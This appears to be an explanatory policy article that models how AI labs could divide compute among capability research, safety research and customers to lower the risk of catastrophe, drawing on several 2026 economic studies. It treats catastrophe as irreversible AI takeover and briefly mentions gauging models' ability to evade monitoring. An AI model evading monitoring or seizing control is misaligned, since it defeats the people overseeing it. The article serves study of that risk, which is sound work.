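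Limits on AI development need a way to measure capability. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits could depend partly on perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Jakub Pachocki favours. Perplexity is calculated directly from pre-training loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

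Pre-training loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. Kaplan described two other drawbacks of using it as a limit in a reply of 4 December. Labs can change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Labs also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast each lab's loss is falling but not the levels.

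The Japanese news site oaoage gives examples from Kaplan's article, with capability scores on AECI, Anthropic's index:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

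A cap on capability compute would close this gap because it counts chips used for reinforcement learning as well as for pre-training. But the same cap would allow more capable models as algorithms improved, whereas a limit on measured ability would not. Kaplan would base such a limit on measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and has offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Governments could use the same measures to decide when to tighten a compute cap.

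## Should compute for safety come from customers or from capability research?

A lab that has to use more of its compute for safety can take it from capability research or from customers. The minimum shares that Lifland and colleagues propose would take it from research and also give customers more. A government could instead leave research alone and take the compute from customers. Gan compares the two options by how much danger each removes for each unit of service that customers lose. For a small increase in safety compute, taking it from customers is better by this measure if they could later use the chips that research no longer needs. Taking it from research is better if they couldn't, or if research already uses more than about 64 per cent of the lab's compute.

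### The model

The model covers the period from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's example, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe (an irreversible AI takeover).

The lab gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers (the letter stands for inference). Every chip has one use at a time, so:

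x + s + i = 1

At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. The lab's total compute, K, doubles every six months, so even a constant share means more chips each month. Four equations describe what the lab gets from these chips.

**Capability:** F′ = φ(F) × √(xK)

F is the capability of the lab's best model, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and F′ is how much it rises per month. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. The term φ(F) is how much AI helps with research, and it grows tenfold over the period.

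**Safety knowledge:** S′ = σ × (½ + ½√(s ÷ 0.05))

At the usual 5 per cent share, the bracket equals 1 and knowledge grows by σ, about 0.086 a month. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with steeply diminishing returns. If the lab used its entire fleet for safety, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

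**Danger:** λ = (h(F) + k(F) × F′) × e^(−S)

The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which catastrophe happens if it hasn't already. One part, h(F), comes from using a model of a given ability, and the risk it adds grows the longer the model is in use. The other part, k(F) × F′, comes from training stronger models. Safety knowledge reduces both parts, and at the usual share it halves them in about eight months. The hazard adds up to H over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

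**Customer services:** b = √(q(F) × iK)

The value of the services depends on model quality, q(F), which rises tenfold, and on the square root of the compute customers get. Each extra chip is therefore worth less to customers than the one before. Gan discounts future services by 3 per cent a year.

### Slowing research

If the lab halves its research share, the square root reduces its pace to about 71 per cent of what it would otherwise be at the same date and level of capability. The square root of compute doubles every 12 months, so the research effort that the full-speed lab accumulates in 18 months is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. The slower lab needs √2 times as long a run-up on that scale:

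2^(T/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2, which gives T = 22.1 months

The period therefore ends 4.1 months late. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute didn't grow, but growth makes up some of the lost time because the slower lab has more chips at each stage than the full-speed lab had at the same stage.

For a lab that uses 5 per cent of its compute for capability research, as it would under the proposed minimum shares, the same formula gives about 33 months. That is a delay of 15 months, longer than the 12 months Gan allows before a foreign rival might overtake.

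### Taking compute from customers

In the main example, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Their share of compute can fall by more than 11.5 per cent, because they lose the least valuable uses first:

√(i ÷ 0.45) = 0.885, which gives i = 0.352

Safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent, while the customers' share falls to 35.2 per cent and research stays at half. The lab then gains safety knowledge 36 per cent faster. By month 18 the hazard is about 43 per cent lower than it would have been, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75 to 58 per cent.

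The lab can reduce the probability further at the same cost to customers by doing more of the safety work early:

| Rule | Safety share | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| One change, after about 12 months | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | The rest of the non-research half | 51% |

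Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the danger that follows. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range, which takes only about the last three months at full speed. Customers also lose less if their compute is cut early, when the fleet is smaller and the models are worse.

The advantage of starting early depends partly on the model's odd assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute. A lab therefore learns as much from 5 per cent of a small fleet as from 5 per cent of a fleet eight times the size. This may be reasonable if safety experiments have to grow along with the models. But if researchers need a certain number of chips to test a method at full scale, waiting for a larger fleet becomes more attractive. Gan shows that compute growth is no longer a reason to start safety work early if the compute-dependent half of learning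 grows with the square root of the fleet's size.

### Why it matters what happens to the freed chips

A percentage point of compute gives safety the same number of chips whether it comes from customers or from capability research, but only taking it from research slows progress. Slower progress gives the lab more time to learn before it reaches the dangerous levels of capability, but it also leaves people exposed to each level for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning matters more, so a point taken from research removes 25 per cent more hazard than one taken from customers.

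It is harder to tell which choice is worse for customers. If the lab takes chips from customers, they lose services now, but better models still arrive on time. If it takes the chips from research, customers keep their share but wait longer for every improvement, and for the point when the lab no longer needs half its fleet for capability research.

How much that last delay costs depends on whether customers can use the freed chips. If they can use all of them, their share jumps to 95 per cent at the end, and their services become 64 per cent more valuable than they were just before, when customers had 35.2 per cent. Every month of delay postpones that gain. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, they return to 45 per cent and gain only 13 per cent, so waiting costs them much less. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety from the allocation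 with 14.8 per cent:

| Source of the compute | Hazard removed | Services lost, as a share of the 18-month total | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

The regulator should take the extra safety compute from customers if they end up with more than 63.5 per cent of compute, and from capability research if they end up with less. At 63.5 per cent, the two sources are equally good.

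Anthropic's registration statement contains evidence for both cases. The single pool of compute and the unmet demand suggest that customers could use many more chips. But the company warns that it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and a site built for training could be an example.

### When research is cheaper in either case

If research takes more than about 64 per cent of a lab's compute, taking compute for safety from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. One percentage point of the fleet is 2 per cent of a research budget that takes half the fleet, but only 1.5 per cent of one that takes 65 per cent, so removing it causes a delay of about 0.09 months instead of 0.11. Customers of such a lab also have less compute, so losing each chip hurts them more. If research takes less than about 42 per cent,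 taking compute from customers does less harm, even if they couldn't use any of the freed chips.

A larger safety programme also strengthens the case for taking compute from research, because each further cut hurts customers more. Once customers have given up about 30 per cent of their services, taking compute from research causes a smaller loss in both cases. If a regulator were willing to sacrifice 69 per cent of services, a lab that took safety compute only from customers could reduce the probability of catastrophe to 30 per cent. A lab that also cut research could reduce it to 21 per cent if customers could use all the freed chips.

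The assumed value of customer services matters at least as much as the research share. If that value grows with the square root of compute, a 1 per cent fall in price should lead customers to buy about 2 per cent more. But Gan cites estimates that demand for tokens rises by only a little over 1 per cent. That would mean the value of extra chips to customers falls faster than the square root implies. Taking a large share of their chips would then remove some of the most valuable ones, and lose far more value than taking the same number from research. These estimates measure short-run responses, and customers may respond more strongly once they have found new uses. Still, the estimates support cutting research without relying on anyone's figures for the compute split.

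### What Anthropic's accounts imply

At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Because this share is above 64 per cent, Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research.

This inference is weak because the 73 per cent includes free users, internal use and safety research. If these together took more than 9 percentage points, capability research would be below the level at which the answer changes. Safety research alone could take about 4 of those points, going by Anthropic's measurement in July. The same method gave a research share of 70 per cent for the earlier hypothetical lab, where capability research took only 44 per cent. The inference could also understate capability research, because the 73 per cent is a minimum.

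The answer also changes from year to year. The equivalent figure for Anthropic in 2025 was 62 per cent, just below the turning point. OpenAI's research share fell from about three quarters in 2024, clearly above the turning point, to about half in 2025, well below it. In the model, a lab's shares stay the same throughout the 18 months unless someone intervenes, but neither company's shares have been that steady.

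Gan has another reason for taking the compute from capability research. If Anthropic is holding back inference to protect research, as Gan infers, it must value the last chip it uses for research more than the revenue that chip could earn. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of competitors, which benefits Anthropic but not the public. A regulator would also count the danger that the research adds, so it would want less research. This argument doesn't depend on the 64 per cent figure. But better models are worth more to customers than they pay for them, which gives the regulator a reason to want more research. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

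### How much depends on assumed dangers

The initial probability of catastrophe doesn't affect which source is cheaper. If it is 25 per cent instead of 75, early safety work using compute taken from customers cuts it to 14 per cent. The break-even share is still 63.5 per cent, because the danger removed by using either source shrinks in the same proportion. People who disagree sharply about the risk could therefore still agree on where to get the compute.

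The productivity of safety research matters far more. Gan bases it on the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent, and treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. If safety research were half as productive and nothing else changed, the risk at full speed would be 94 per cent, and taking 11.5 per cent of services from customers would reduce it only to 88 per cent. The reduction would be about 5 percentage points instead of 17. At a tenth of the assumed productivity, the harm from longer exposure to dangerous models outweighs the benefit of more time to learn. Taking compute from customers then requires less sacrifice than taking it from capability research, even if customers can't use any freed chips.

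The productivity of safety research also limits what any rule can achieve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a government that promises to keep the monthly risk below about 1 per cent and to delay progress by at most a year. The government can keep both promises only if the lab makes its final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety knowledge. Even if the lab used every chip for safety research, that would take 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises, however the lab divides its compute.

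The model also assumes that danger ends with the 18-month period, perhaps because an AI that people still control can help make its successors safe. If the danger instead continued at full strength and faded only as knowledge grew, the rule that takes 11.5 per cent from customers would leave a 99 per cent probability of catastrophe, but the break-even share would rise only to about 66 per cent. The model is therefore more useful for comparing the two sources of compute than for predicting how much either would improve safety.

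### Safety work that makes models more capable

Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work and looks for fixed shares that do reasonably well in all of them. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the regulator loses almost nothing by choosing the shares in advance. At the 11.5 per cent sacrifice, the probability of catastrophe under the chosen shares is within 0.15 percentage points of the probability under the best constant shares for each version.

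The other three versions count each chip used for safety as a fifth of a chip used for capability research. At the 14.5 per cent safety share that the regulator chooses, research is then about 2 per cent faster and the period ends roughly a week early. The probability of catastrophe hardly changes, but customers get better models sooner and so lose less than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this could have used the difference for more safety research and lowered the probability of catastrophe by up to another 5.9 points.

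In these tests, misjudging how far safety work advances capability therefore leads to much worse results than misjudging how well safety work works. The result covers only one effect size, a fifth, and assumes that outsiders can see which chips are used for safety work, which they often can't. Anthropic's safety figure leaves out mixed work, so it can't show how large the effect is.

### What rivals would do

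The allocation model has a single lab and represents competition only through the 12-month limit on delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition among three labs for a commercial prize. A lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses, but each lab considers only part of the danger it creates.

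In the model, if a government made all three labs use 25 per cent of their compute for safety, they would race harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent and leaving customers with nothing. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. By the equations above, it would have fallen to about 46 per cent if the labs had kept research at half, so the extra research cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. This outcome is extreme partly because the labs' goals in the model include the final prize but not revenue from customers along the way. A real lab would keep serving customers because it needs the revenue. Even so, a minimum share for safety needs to be paired with a limit on research, or customers could lose more compute than the regulator intended.

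One lab cutting its research achieves much less than a rule that makes every lab do so. If one lab cut research to 10 per cent of its compute, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 46 per cent, and the probability would be 68 per cent. If all three labs had to cut to 10 per cent, the probability would be 52 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit research, so Gan expects the labs to have as much incentive to race as before.

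*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar race in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. The model has no customers to take compute from, so more safety always means less speed. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. According to the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

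A single-lab model can't show how competition affects where compute for safety should come from. Giving every firm more resources can make the race safer when there are only a few firms, because they use some of the extra for safety, but it makes the race more dangerous when there are many. A regulator could therefore do harm by reducing the total number of chips at a few frontier labs, even if moving some of their chips from research to safety would help. Bueno de Mesquita et al. also expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to safety. In Gan's model of competing labs, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

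Faster safety research does not necessarily stop a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that, in a model with two firms, racing can remain stable even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

### How much safety is worth buying

A regulator also has to decide how much safety to buy, which Gan leaves open by simply fixing the services that customers may lose. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, approaches this through the value that American agencies place on a life, about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. His basic formula is:

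spending on safety ÷ all other spending = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in safety spending reduces that risk by 0.01 per cent of its size. The formula then gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. The full model gives much larger figures. It assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no value.

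This result varies a great deal with the assumptions. Across 10 million runs with different values, the best amount of safety spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs. It also falls to zero if safety spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case. Jones's answer therefore depends, like Gan's, on how much protection safety work provides, which has not been measured.

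One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, almost six times what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. If the right amount is close to Jones's average, reallocating chips within the labs could cover only a small part of it, and most would have to come from public money. But the labs might not have enough people or good problems to use that much money well.

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. The tax would fall on both customer and research compute, since both use the same chips. The higher price could also change how labs use the chips they still buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that among similar competitors, more expensive compute makes AI safer only if performance grows faster with compute than safety does. Spending the revenue is also difficult, because in their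 model subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes things worse.

### What data would settle the question

Gan names four things to measure: research compute, customers' use of inference along with idle capacity, progress in capability, and how much particular safety work reduces the estimated danger.

The figure labs could most easily supply is the share of their compute that goes to research. It would have to exclude compute used for safety work, by free users and by staff outside research, but it wouldn't have to be very precise. An error of 3 percentage points would rarely matter for a lab with a research share of 50 or 75 per cent, though it would matter for a lab with a share near 42 or 64 per cent.

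Usage records could show whether customers would use freed chips. Anthropic's unmet demand suggests that customers would use some more compute, but it does not establish that they would use twice as much at a price that covers its cost. A lab could learn more by raising usage limits for a random group of customers and recording how much of the extra they use. Changing prices for a similar group would show how quickly the value of additional compute falls.

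Someone also has to measure how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. If the exponent is below 0.31, rather than the square root's 0.5, research is the cheaper source even if customers can use all the freed chips. If it is above 0.85, customers are the cheaper source even if they can use none of them. Redwood Research prefers an exponent of 0.45 for experiment compute, which is between those limits but closer to the lower one. The exponent for all research compute is probably higher, because a cut would also leave fewer chips for the AI agents that do the research. Labs already move chips in and out of research when demand surges, as OpenAI did in March 2025, and their internal records of progress before and after such moves could narrow the estimate.

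The reduction in risk from safety work is the hardest to measure. Independent assessors could estimate a model's risk before and after a lab applies a new safety method, and compare the change with the compute used to develop the method. Those estimates would still rest largely on judgement, because nobody can observe how often a catastrophe would have happened.
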